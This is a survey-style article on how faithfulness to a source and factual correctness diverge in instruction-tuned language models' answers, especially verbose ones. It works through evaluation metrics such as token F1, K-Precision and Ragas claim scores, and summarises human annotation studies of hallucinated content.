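# Faithfulness and factual correctness in instruction-tuned language models: verbosity and unsupported content in generated answers

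## What faithfulness and factual correctness measure, and how they come apart

Faithfulness and factual correctness are two standards for judging a language model's answer to a question that comes with a source text, or context, such as a web page, a company manual or a handful of search results. An answer is faithful to the extent that its content appears in the source or follows from it, whether or not the source is true. An answer is factually correct to the extent that it agrees with the facts. The two standards give the same result if the source is accurate and the model keeps to it. They give different results when the source contains an error, when the model adds material of its own, or when the reference used to check correctness covers only some of the facts.

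The difference between faithfulness and factual correctness is hard to ignore in models trained to follow instructions, because they often give longer answers than the question needs. Someone who asks for the capital of Canada may get the population as well. Each extra detail may be missing from the source, false, or both. Extra details also raise some of the scores researchers use and lower others.

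### How a model comes to answer from a text

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When given a question, it continues the text, which may produce an answer or more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, after which it reliably responds to questions with answers.

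Preference training usually follows. People or other models compare several responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from feedback typically does this using a learned score for responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Models that have had both kinds of training are also commonly called "instruction-tuned".

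A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved text as a second source. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a framework for diagnosing RAG systems, describes them as two components in sequence. A retriever takes the question and a collection of documents and returns the *k* most relevant chunks of text. A generator, which is the language model, then takes the question and those chunks and produces the response. The generator can still draw on its parametric knowledge, and readers cannot tell from the wording of the answer which source a given statement came from.

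### Four kinds of claim

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished the two standards in a study of models that compress a BBC news article into one sentence. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, then checked separately whether it was true. One model wrote about a Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin" who wanted to stand for Labour in the 2016 London mayoral election. The article was about Zac Goldsmith and gave no year. The year is correct, but no Conservative MP is named Zac Goldwin, so the sentence contained one unsupported detail that was true and another that was false.

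Judging the whole sentence at once would hide this, so researchers now tend to split answers into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims that may get different verdicts. Each claim is either supported by the source or not, and either true or false.

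An answer ordinarily succeeds by being both supported by its source and true. *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for Ragas, an open-source library of evaluation metrics, pairs a question about the first Super Bowl with a source that dates the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" to January 15, 1967. An answer with that date gets the maximum score. The words "Super Bowl" don't appear in the source, so an answer can count as supported without matching the source's wording.

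A claim can also be supported by the context and still be false. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had a language model write passages of invented evidence that wood is magnetic, and then asked why a tree branch floats on water. The answer that wood is magnetic is faithful to such a passage, and the benchmark marks it as correct because the benchmark tests adherence to the context.

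In the summary above, the year 2016 is unsupported but true, and "Zac Goldwin" is unsupported and false. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, divides unsupported claims into contradictions, such as a dose that the source rules out, and additions, such as clinical information that the source lacks. Either kind can be true, and the year 2016 is a true addition. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of a true contradiction, in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998.

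Verbosity mostly adds content that isn't in the references, which *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) calls over-specification. For example, a student asks what she needs in order to study in some country, the references list documents A and B, and the model lists A, B, C and D. C and D are plausible and may even be real requirements, but the references don't show whether they are.

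Maynez and colleagues annotated summaries from 2020 models and found that more than 90% of the unsupported details the models added were false. That ratio may not hold for later models, because a model with more knowledge in its weights has more true details to add. In the same study, the pretrained models already had the largest share of true additions.

Published schemes do not always use the same four categories. Perez gave models a brief of computed figures about a neighbourhood and labelled each claim in their answers by origin and by correctness. In an invented passage about central Paris that illustrates the scheme, "over 90 restaurants" is a misreading, because the brief records 79, and "three metro stations" is a hallucination, because the brief has nothing on transit. Both claims are unsupported, but the labels distinguish the error that came from careless reading from the one that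 came from outside the brief. The scheme has no category for a claim that accurately repeats a mistake in the brief, because Perez treats the brief as correct wherever it conflicts with the facts about the real neighbourhood.

RAGChecker names three of the four combinations. A correct claim that no retrieved chunk supports counts as "self-knowledge". An incorrect claim counts as "noise sensitivity" if a chunk supports it and as "hallucination" if none does. But a claim is treated as incorrect whenever it is absent from the reference answer, which the benchmark stores with each question. A true claim that a chunk supports therefore counts as noise sensitivity if the reference answer omits it, just as a false claim repeated from a chunk does.

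### One word, several measures

Papers define these terms differently, which can mislead readers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "factuality" for agreement with an established outside authority, and "hallucination" for conflict with the model's input or training data. By these definitions, a model whose training data end in 2023 might name the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics, which would be unfactual but not a hallucination. If the user's document places the 2024 games in another city and the model answers "Paris", the answer is correct but still counts as a hallucination because it conflicts with the input. Maynez and colleagues used "extrinsic" hallucination to mean material from outside the article, whereas Bang and colleagues use it to mean material that does not agree with the training data.

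"Faithfulness" has at least two conflicting definitions. DeepEval, another evaluation library, computes it as the absence of claims that contradict the context. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers that a model wrote with no source scored 0.978, while answers written from retrieved passages scored 0.893 to 0.902, because with no context there was nothing to contradict. Under such a measure, a verbose answer can add unsupported claims without lowering its score, as long as they don't contradict the context.

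Faithfulness can also refer to how the model produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and causally influenced it. If a model answers "Berlin" from its weights and then attaches a document about Germany's capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Comparing the answer with the document cannot detect this, because the text would be the same if the model had used the document. The rest of the literature on verbose answers measures faithfulness as a relation between an answer and a source, which does not show whether the source influenced the answer.

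Definitions of faithfulness also have to cover abstention, where the model declines to answer. *MAM-AI* does not count omission or refusal as unfaithful, because such an answer invents nothing. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, notes that a response acknowledging missing evidence can be faithful and still incorrect if the question had an answer. A formula that divides by the number of claims is undefined for a bare "I don't know", which contains no claims.

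### Scores that count words

The oldest scores in question answering compare the model's answer with the reference answer. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark with more than 100,000 questions, set the pattern. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise. The other score, F1, treats both texts as bags of tokens, without regard to order. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If the overlap is the number of tokens that the two bags share, then:

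- token precision = overlap ÷ tokens in the answer
- token recall = overlap ÷ tokens in the reference
- token F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Where a question has several references, the best F1 among them counts.

For the question about Canada's capital, the reference answer is "Ottawa" and the source is "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada". The model answers, "Ottawa is the capital of Canada, with a population of 1,017,449". This answer comes from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023), which also proposed K-Precision, the source-based score below. Without its articles, the answer has nine tokens, and only "Ottawa" matches the reference. Exact match is therefore 0, token precision is 1/9 and token recall is 1, so token F1 is (2 × 1/9 × 1) ÷ (1/9 + 1), or 0.2.

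That figure is low almost entirely because of the answer's length. When an answer of *L* tokens contains a whole reference of *r* tokens, recall is 1, precision is *r*/*L*, and F1 is 2*r* ÷ (*L* + *r*). For a one-word reference, a three-token answer such as "It is Ottawa" can score at most 0.5 and a nineteen-token answer at most 0.1, even if the other tokens are all true. Differences in length also lower human scores, though by less. On SQuAD's test set, human answers matched the other annotators' answers exactly only 77.0% of the time, mostly because one person included an inessential phrase that another left out.

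K-Precision swaps the reference for the source:

- K-Precision = answer tokens that also occur in the source ÷ tokens in the answer

Without its article, the source has six tokens: Ottawa, is, capital, city, of, Canada. Five of the answer's nine tokens match one of these, so K-Precision is 5/9. This assumes that each source token can match only once. The answer contains "of" twice and the source contains it once, so counting both would give 6/9. The denominator counts only the answer's tokens, so a long source does not lower the score. The score falls only when a larger share of the answer's words come from outside the source.

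### Scores that count claims

Claim-level scores replace tokens with atomic claims, and replace word matching with a judgement, nowadays usually by a language model, on whether one text supports another. Ragas defines faithfulness this way:

- claim-level faithfulness = claims in the answer that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

In its worked example, the source gives Einstein's birth date as 14 March 1879, and the answer gives his birthplace as Germany and the date as 20 March 1879. The source supports the place but not the date, so the score is 0.5. The Ottawa answer also contains two claims, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and that it has 1,017,449 inhabitants. The source supports the first claim but does not include the population, so claim-level faithfulness is 1/2.

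Ragas' *Factual Correctness* compares the answer with the reference. Claims in the answer that the reference contains are true positives (TP), claims in the answer that it lacks are false positives (FP), and reference claims missing from the answer are false negatives (FN). Then:

- claim precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- claim recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- claim F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

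The library reports F1 by default. The reference "Ottawa", read together with the question, is one claim. The Ottawa answer has one true positive, one false positive and no false negatives, so its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

If we add the population to the source, so that it reads "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada, with a population of 1,017,449", and leave the answer unchanged, we get the scores in the middle column of the table. The last column gives the scores for the one-word answer "Ottawa", which are the same with either source.

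| Score | Long answer, population not in source | Long answer, population in source | Answer "Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token precision | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Token recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token F1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| K-Precision | 5/9 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim-level faithfulness | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim precision | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Claim recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

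The long answer is now completely faithful, but its factual correctness is still 0.67. Nothing in it is false, since the population it gives is the city's count in Canada's 2021 census. The score is low because the reference doesn't include a population.

If the model had instead written 2,017,449, an invented figure, every score in the first column would stay the same, because these formulas compare the answer only with the source and the reference. The two answers do differ in factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true according to some outside body of evidence. Factual precision is 1 for the answer with the census figure and 1/2 for the answer with the invented one.

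Claim F1 also cannot distinguish a long answer with an extra detail from a short one with a missing detail. In a Ragas example, the answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the reference also gives the tower's height. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.67, the same as for the earlier answer with an extra detail. Evaluations therefore need to report precision and recall separately.

In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) explicitly chose recall over F1 to measure correctness. They describe F1 as the harsher measure and recall as the softer one, since recall ignores anything in the answer beyond the reference. Their example is a model that names Germany as Einstein's birthplace and adds the country's population. They used recall because their dataset's annotators had not considered extra material. But recall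 also ignores false additions, so an answer containing the right word can score 1 however many falsehoods surround it.

Claim-level scores depend on how finely the answers are split into claims. Ragas lets the user choose this, so a sentence describing Einstein as a physicist who developed relativity and contributed to quantum mechanics can count as three claims or one. If the Ottawa sentence were kept whole, the source that omits the population would support only part of it, and a strict judge would have to lower its faithfulness from 1/2 to 0. Claim-level scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies split their answers in similar ways.

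### Three explanations of a gap

With ideal measurement, there is little room for a model to score high on faithfulness and low on factual correctness. Let an answer have *n* claims, of which *a* are supported and true, *b* supported and false, *c* unsupported and true, and *d* unsupported and false. Faithfulness is (*a* + *b*) ÷ *n* and factual precision is (*a* + *c*) ÷ *n*, so faithfulness minus precision is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*. The false additions, *d*, cancel out because they lower both scores equally. Faithfulness can therefore exceed precision only if the answer repeats more false claims from its source than it adds true claims of its own. Any other gap in this direction must come from how the scores were measured.

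One explanation, then, is a scoring effect in which true extra detail lowers precision and F1, as though it were false, because the reference omits it. This fully explains the Ottawa answer's score once the source includes the population. If a scoring effect causes a reported gap, the gap should shrink when researchers score by recall, and largely vanish when they check the extra claims against outside evidence.

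Another explanation for the gap is that the source itself is defective. FaithEval covers the main types of defect. A source can be false, like the passage on magnetic wood. It can be inconsistent, as when two documents give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*, so that an answer with either name has support. It can also be incomplete, as when the question is about commuters in Dallas in 2009 and the text gives figures for 2015. False sources produce faithful errors, the *b* in the formula. Incomplete sources reverse the gap, because a model that correctly supplies the missing information from parametric knowledge adds to *c* and looks less faithful than it is accurate. Ming and colleagues made their contexts defective on purpose, so the benchmark shows that these cases are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are. Estimating that requires checking the sources themselves.

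The remaining explanation, and the one that worries people who deploy these systems, is that the model adds false claims. Strict claim-level scores for faithfulness and correctness both drop in that case, so false additions create a gap only if the faithfulness measure misses them. A measure that counts only contradictions of the source ignores unsupported additions by design. K-Precision barely penalizes a wrong number among words copied from the source. One invented figure in an otherwise copied twenty-token answer leaves the score at 0.95. Average faithfulness and correctness scores are compatible with all three explanations, so to show that false additions are responsible, researchers have to check the claims missing from the source against evidence from outside both the source and the reference.

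## What human annotators found in the answers

People who compare an answer with its source can recognise a paraphrase or a harmless extra detail that an automatic metric would penalise. Adlakha and colleagues, who proposed K-Precision, collected such judgements in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They released the study in 2023 and published it in 2024, so it describes early instruction-tuned models.

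The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, was trained on more than 1,800 tasks, over 200 of which were question answering. Alpaca was trained on demonstrations generated by GPT-3. GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 were chat models. For comparison, the researchers also tested FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), a much smaller model fine-tuned separately on each question set, so it imitates the style of the reference answers.

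The questions came from three datasets built on Wikipedia. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, HotpotQA has questions that need at least two passages to answer, and TopiOCQA has questions asked during a conversation. Reference answers average about two words in Natural Questions and HotpotQA and about eleven in TopiOCQA. The prompt contained an instruction to answer the question given the passages, but no instruction to be brief.

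### Correct answers that the scores rejected

Four graduate students in language processing judged the correctness of 1,200 answers, 100 per model from each question set. The sample covered only questions for which the retriever had found the gold passage, the one known to contain the answer, so a failed retrieval could not explain a wrong answer. Two students labelled each answer, agreeing 92% of the time, and a third settled disagreements.

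The students judged 961 answers correct and 239 incorrect. Exact match accepted only 22% of the correct answers and just one of the incorrect ones. The correct answers had a median token F1 of only 0.33 but a median recall of 1.

Of the correct answers, 448 had an F1 of 0.3 or less. Adlakha and colleagues sorted these by cause and found that 60.81% scored low because they were more elaborate than the reference answer. One example is a HotpotQA question about the theatre where the composer and lyricist of the musical *Big Fish* is a residential artist. The reference answer is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca named the theatre in a full sentence of 20 tokens, not counting articles, which gives an F1 of 2 × 3 ÷ (20 + 3), or 0.26. Most of the extra words repeat the question. The new information is the composer's name, Andrew Lippa, and the theatre's location in New York City.

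Another 10.81% of the low-scoring correct answers were replies to open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. Recall doesn't help much with those, but it still correlated better with the students' verdicts than the other word-matching scores did. Its rank correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, reached 0.67.

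This is strong evidence of a scoring effect, but it doesn't show whether the extra details were accurate. The researchers judged correctness only on the part of an answer that met the user's need. An answer naming Ottawa as Canada's capital could count as correct even if it then gave the wrong population. The 961 correct answers therefore provide little evidence about factual precision.

Across all of Natural Questions, the ranking of the models depended on the score used. All figures in the table are percentages. The first three scores are for answers written from retrieved passages. FiD used 100 passages, and the other models used eight each. K-Precision is for answers written from the gold passage.

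| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | Token recall | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.57 | 53.93 | 54.45 | not reported |
| Flan-T5 | 41.16 | 50.62 | 54.03 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.84 | 19.50 | 48.82 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.41 | 16.22 | 57.98 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2 | 0.64 | 9.78 | 59.28 | 69.4 |

Llama-2 had the lowest exact match score of the models compared but the highest recall. GPT-3.5 had higher recall than FiD on all three question sets. Recall somewhat favors long answers, since each additional word could match the reference, but it averaged only 0.23 on the answers that the students had judged incorrect.

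### How much the passages supported

To test faithfulness, the researchers gave the models the gold passage directly. The same four students marked each answer as "fully", "partially" or "not at all" supported by the passage. The researchers removed cases where the passage was irrelevant to the question, which left 544 answers. The passage fully supported 85.3% of them, partially supported 9% and did not support 5.7%.

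The wholly unsupported answers were generally short. In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, Flan-T5 was asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils and answered "1835", although the passage explains that pencils never contained lead. The partially supported answers mostly followed the wording of the passage but changed a detail. For instance, GPT-3.5 gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 10–15 miles per hour, while the passage gives about 9.9. In other cases, a model added a needless fact to a good answer. When asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 answered London and added Mullingar, which was true but not mentioned in the passage.

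These judgements seem to conflict with the K-Precision scores. Annotators judged that the passages fully supported 85.3% of answers, yet about a third of the tokens from GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Alpaca had no match in the gold passage on Natural Questions.

Pooling is part of the explanation, because the 85.3% covers all four models and all three question sets, including Flan-T5, whose short answers mostly reuse words from the passage. A simple average of K-Precision over the same models and sets is about 77%, so under a quarter of the tokens are unmatched.

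The rest arises because K-Precision counts paraphrases as mismatches, along with any function word that does not occur in the passage. The dragonfly passage writes "mph" and GPT-3.5 wrote "miles per hour", so "miles" and "hour" have no match in the quoted text even though the unit is right. A reader sees one unsupported claim there, but the score falls for several words. A K-Precision of 65.5% therefore does not mean that a third of GPT-3.5's claims lacked support.

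Another experiment in the same study supports the same conclusion. When Adlakha and colleagues replaced the gold passage with eight retrieved ones on Natural Questions, K-Precision rose from 65.5% to 81.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 69.4% to 83.3% for Llama-2, even though the retrieved passages included the gold passage for only 37% of the questions. A longer source contains more common words, so more of an answer's tokens match it by chance. Chance matches may not explain the whole rise, however, because the models wrote new answers from the retrieved passages, which may have supported some of the additional details.

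K-Precision's rank correlation with the students' faithfulness verdicts was 0.50, slightly below the 0.55 of a GPT-4 judge. That makes it useful on large samples, but a model that paraphrases can still easily look less faithful than one that copies.

### Declining to answer

The researchers also tested whether the models would decline to answer when given an irrelevant passage. They gave each model a passage that the retriever had ranked below 1,000th, which was related to the question but very unlikely to answer it. Using a new instruction, they told the model to respond "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. They then repeated the test with the gold passage, which the model should answer from. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses in which the model declined to answer, first with the irrelevant passage and then with the gold one.

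| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0 / 24.8 | 77.1 / 1.6 | 40.8 / 7.7 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.3 / 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4 / 47.4 | 98.2 / 25.5 | 88.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-2 | 97.8 / 57.8 | 97.7 / 61.5 | 79.1 / 52.4 |

When given irrelevant passages, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 almost always declined to answer, while Alpaca almost always answered. But Llama-2 also declined more than half the time when the passage contained the answer. A high rate of abstention on irrelevant passages is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which passages are relevant.

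Abstaining too often also distorts the other scores. With retrieved passages on Natural Questions, the new instruction raised GPT-3.5's K-Precision from 81.5% to 96.3% and cut its recall from 58.0% to 34.1%. The scoring treated "I don't know" as though it were one of the passages, so each bare refusal counted as perfectly faithful. Llama-2's K-Precision fell from 83.3% to 76.5%. It often explained its refusals in words that didn't occur in the passages.

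### Correct but unfaithful, or faithful but incorrect

Adlakha and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 were good at answering correctly but had trouble staying faithful to the source. Whether models appear correct but unfaithful, or faithful but factually weak, depends heavily on the choice of metrics.

Extra words lower an answer's K-Precision but not its recall, so a verbose model scored on these two metrics looks correct but unfaithful. On Natural Questions, for example, Llama-2 has the best recall but a K-Precision almost 25 points below Flan-T5's. Extra words also lower exact match and F1, but human readers judging support accept paraphrase and repetition, so verbose models look faithful but factually weak when those metrics are paired with human judgements. Llama-2's exact match was 0.64%, for example, although the students found full support for 85.3% of the answers in the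 pooled sample.

The study doesn't break down the students' faithfulness judgments by model, so the finding that the chat models were less faithful than Flan-T5 is also based on K-Precision alone. Some of that gap may therefore be an effect of the scoring too.

The trade-off between recall and K-Precision does not appear in every question set. On HotpotQA, Flan-T5 led the four tuned models on both recall (71.3%) and K-Precision (92.1%), but it had the advantage of training data that included HotpotQA questions. TopiOCQA gives a cleaner comparison because none of the instruction-tuning data included it. On that set, GPT-3.5 had higher recall than Flan-T5 (67.4% vs. 52.5%) but lower K-Precision (69.6% vs. 86.4%). Because both models are instruction-tuned, comparing the terse Flan-T5 with the more verbose GPT-3.5 cannot show how instruction tuning affected either.

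### Unsupported spans in longer answers

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that call for more than a two-word answer, and the models' answers averaged 119 words. The 989 questions were about daily life, such as how to prepare for an ultrasound, and each came with three web passages. The models were instructed to answer strictly from the passages and to use a given sentence if the passages didn't contain the answer. Six models also wrote descriptions of local businesses from structured data and customer reviews, and summaries of news articles, bringing the total to 17,790 responses.

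The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields. They marked every span of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. Two annotators labeled each response independently, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. They found at least one such span in 29.1% of the answers to questions and 68.6% of the business descriptions. For news summaries, the rate was 27.6% to 30.9%, depending on the articles' origin.

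The rate for business descriptions needs careful interpretation because the prompt asked for 100 to 200 words regardless of what the data contained. In addition, about 18% of the marked spans came from how annotators treated blank fields. If the data left a field such as outdoor seating blank and the model wrote that the restaurant had none, they marked the statement as unsupported.

Niu and colleagues sorted the spans by whether they contradicted the source or added to it, and by whether the problem was evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, a model wrote in a summary that a team had airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu, when most had gone by road. Subtle additions vary widely in importance. When a reviewer praised a restaurant's happy hour, the model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. When a recipe called for onions, the model wrote "cooked onions". Additions were considerably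 more common than conflicts, especially in question answering.

Models differed enormously on the same questions. The percentages of answers in the table follow from the paper's counts over 989 questions.

| Model | Answers with a marked span | Marked spans per 100 words | Marked spans that may be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 0.06 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 0.12 | 37% |
| Llama-2 70B | 32.4% | 0.40 | 32% |
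| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 0.59 | 28% |
| Llama-2 13B | 40.3% | 0.48 | 33% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.6% | 0.59 | 25% |

The last column comes from an additional label for information that the source lacked but that might well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Annotators applied this label to 846 of 2,927 spans (29%) in question answering, but to only 13.5% of spans across all three tasks. The remaining spans are not all false, because they include details that nobody could verify, and annotators judged whether information was plausible without checking it against evidence. Still, the question answering figure is well above what the older summaries studied by Maynez and colleagues would suggest, since more than 90% of the unsupported details in those summaries were false.

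When the researchers divided the responses to each task into three groups by length, the average number of marked spans per response generally rose with length, partly because a longer answer has more room for errors. The position of the spans is more informative. In question answering and news summarisation, they clustered towards the end of the response, where one would expect a model to put material beyond the core of the answer. The length of the source made almost no difference in question answering, with an average of 0.49 to 0.51 spans per response in each of the three source-length groups.

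Length explains only a small part of the differences between models. The counts and densities imply that Llama-2 7B's answers were about 170 words long and GPT-4's about 85. Llama-2 7B's answers were therefore twice as long, but they contained twenty times as many marked spans, or about ten times as many per hundred words. GPT-4's answers show that a fairly long answer can still be mostly grounded.

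RAGTruth and Adlakha's study both tested the Llama-2 7B chat model. In RAGTruth, annotators marked at least one span in 51.6% of its responses, whereas the students in Adlakha's study found 14.7% of the pooled answers less than fully supported. These rates are hard to compare because a single marked span counted against a response in RAGTruth, and a 170-word answer gives an annotator many more claims to question than a one-sentence answer.

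### What readers prefer

Unsupported content would do less harm if readers noticed it and chose a different answer. In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) compared a fine-tuned FiD model with GPT-3 on TopiOCQA conversations. GPT-3 answered either with retrieved passages or from parametric knowledge alone. Answers averaged 9 words for FiD, 24 for GPT-3 with passages, 20 for GPT-3 without them, and 11 for the human references.

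Two annotators judged 500 answers from each system. They called an answer "grounded" if the document contained it or a paraphrase of it, and "faithful" if it also answered the question and fitted the conversation. If the document contains the word "Castellano", for example, then "Castellano" is a grounded but unfaithful answer to a question about Spain's capital. FiD's answers were grounded 62.4% of the time, and GPT-3's were grounded 46.2% of the time with passages and 22.6% without. However, the annotators compared every answer with the gold passage rather than the passages the retriever had supplied. Some answers that failed the test may have been faithful to the retrieved passages, which helps to explain why these figures are so far below the 85.3% in Adlakha's study.

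The researchers then showed readers a question, the conversation so far, the gold passage and two answers. Five people judged each of 250 examples, and they could choose both answers or neither. They chose GPT-3 with passages 70% of the time and FiD 33% of the time. Of the GPT-3 answers they chose, 48% were unfaithful, even though they could check the answers against the gold passage. When GPT-3 answered without passages, 66% of its chosen answers were unfaithful.

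Length alone does not seem to explain which answers readers preferred. They also preferred the human answers to FiD's, by 74% to 46%, although the human answers were only two words longer on average and were almost always faithful. A further experiment suggests that form matters more than length. Chiesurin and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed in one feature and asked people which they trusted more. People favored answers that repeated more of the question's words, by 58% to 32%, and complete sentences over fragments, by 66% to 26%. They would presumably trust "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" more than "Ottawa" on both counts.

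Every answer in that experiment was faithful, and the participants knew it, so the results concern style, not people's ability to detect errors. The researchers noticed that GPT-3 often added information that could have been true, but they left checking it to future work. Some readers who preferred an unfaithful answer may therefore have chosen one that was factually correct.

### Limits of the annotations

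Only a few people made these labels. Four students read all of Adlakha's sample, and one of Chiesurin's two faithfulness annotators was a co-author of the paper. Adlakha's 544 faithfulness judgements work out to about 45 for each model on each question set. With samples that small, a true rate of 85% could easily be measured as 75% or 95%, so the judgements could not reliably rank the models even if the study had reported each model separately. Short factual questions also test only whether a model found the answer, not how often it would add something false in a long explanation.

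Annotators can agree closely and still miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined version that adds 3,540 spans. The refined labels mark at least one span in 676 responses where the original annotators marked none. In a typical miss, the source reported that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Overgeneralisations made up 39% of the new spans, and errors of number or logic made up 25%. Only 8% came from the model's prior knowledge interfering with the source. If the refined labels are right, the original hallucination rates are too low, and much of what the annotators missed was distorted source material rather than outside facts.

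*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that three language models, acting as judges, found hallucinations in 74%, 78% and 98% of 176 RAGTruth answers that human annotators had marked as free of them. The paper does not establish whether the annotators or the models were right. The model that flagged 98% of the answers is probably too strict to be of much use, but the other two may have found some real errors that the annotators missed.

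*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems with a newer corpus that has more annotations per answer (up to six) and longer sources (9,300 characters on average, about seven times the length of those in RAGTruth's question answering). Annotators labeled the answers sentence by sentence and found content that the source contradicted or didn't mention in 35% of 3,224 answers. The answers come from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model released in 2024, so even this corpus doesn't cover the models of 2026.

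Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer had almost no word overlap with the reference, because they expected such answers to contain more hallucinations. All three models then answered those questions. The 35% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models hallucinate in general. Even in this sample, the annotators found nothing unfaithful in about two-thirds of the answers.

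## Automatic scoring of claims and tokens

Human annotators can read a few hundred answers, but evaluations often involve thousands, so researchers mostly use language models to score them. Claim-based scorers check each claim in an answer, while token-level detectors mark the words that seem to lack support. Both make mistakes, some of which matter more in longer answers.

### How a claim-based scorer works

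A claim-based scorer splits an answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, checks it against some evidence, and averages the verdicts. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the evaluation library of that name, does most of this with two prompts to GPT-3.5. The model first receives the question and the answer, with instructions to write one or more statements from each sentence. It then receives the source and the statements, with instructions to give a short explanation and then a yes-or-no verdict for each statement.

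FActScore (Min et al., 2023) also splits answers into claims, but it checks them against an outside body of knowledge, originally Wikipedia, so its score estimates factual precision. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses web search instead. A language model rewrites each claim to stand alone, drops claims irrelevant to the question, sends search queries about the rest, and decides whether the results support them. Suppose an answer about Ottawa includes the city's population, which the source doesn't give. A correct figure fails a Ragas check but should pass SAFE, while an invented one should fail both.

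SAFE's developers also wanted to penalise answers that say too little, so they defined a score called F1@K. K is the number of true claims that a reader is assumed to want:

- recall at K = the smaller of 1 and (supported claims ÷ K)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

With K set to 10, an answer containing five true claims and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.67. An answer with ten or thirty true claims and nothing else would score 1. The score therefore favors longer answers up to K true claims, and extra true claims beyond K do not change it.

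Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 Wikipedia pages about events from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without any context. Two annotators picked the more faithful answer of each pair, and Ragas scores matched their choice 95% of the time. When ChatGPT directly rated the answers from 0 to 10, its ratings matched their choice 72% of the time.

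This test was easy because the events happened after the model's reported training data ended, so an answer written without the page was unlikely to match it. On the same questions, Ispas and colleagues found that K-Precision, which only counts shared words, picked the right answer 96% of the time. Choosing between a grounded answer and an ungrounded one is also much easier than finding one unsupported claim in a long, otherwise grounded answer.

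### Where the steps go wrong on long answers

A scorer can check only the claims it extracts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) scored explanations of decisions in Formula 1 races by looking for set types of claim, such as pit-stop laps and finishing positions. One model's explanation mentioned a driver, Verstappen, and a swing in the title fight, neither of which was in the data the model had received. These statements didn't belong to any of the set types, so the scorer ignored them and gave the explanation a perfect score.

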